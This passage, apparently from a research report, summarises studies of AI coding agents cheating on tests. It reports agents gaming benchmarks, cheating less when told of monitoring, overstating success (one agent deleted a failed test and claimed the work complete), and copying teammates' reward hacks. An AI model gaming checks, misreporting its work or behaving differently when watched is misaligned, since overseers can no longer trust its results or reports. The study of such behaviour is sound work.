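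How often a model takes shortcuts also varies with the test. Thaman found no exploits by the newest Claude models in an environment without internet access. In Dreadnode's first condition, where agents could search the web and had no rule against it, the six Claude models showed signs of cheating in 44.2% of attempts, more than any other company's models. The studies may not have tested the same Claude models, but such a wide gap suggests that neither figure describes a fixed trait. The Claude models' rate fell to 6.5% with the detailed warning. That warning told agents that someone was monitoring the test, so the lower rate may not predict how they behave when they expect no monitoring.

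Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely overstated their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. We should expect a much lower rate in everyday use than in tests designed to expose cheating, because everyday tasks are rarely impossible and seldom have an answer key within reach. However, the 2% covers only severe cases, and an agent can get an unearned pass on a benchmark without saying anything false.

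Most of these tests run one agent at a time, so they may miss cheating that spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A low cheating rate measured with single agents therefore may not hold for a team that shares a record of past work.
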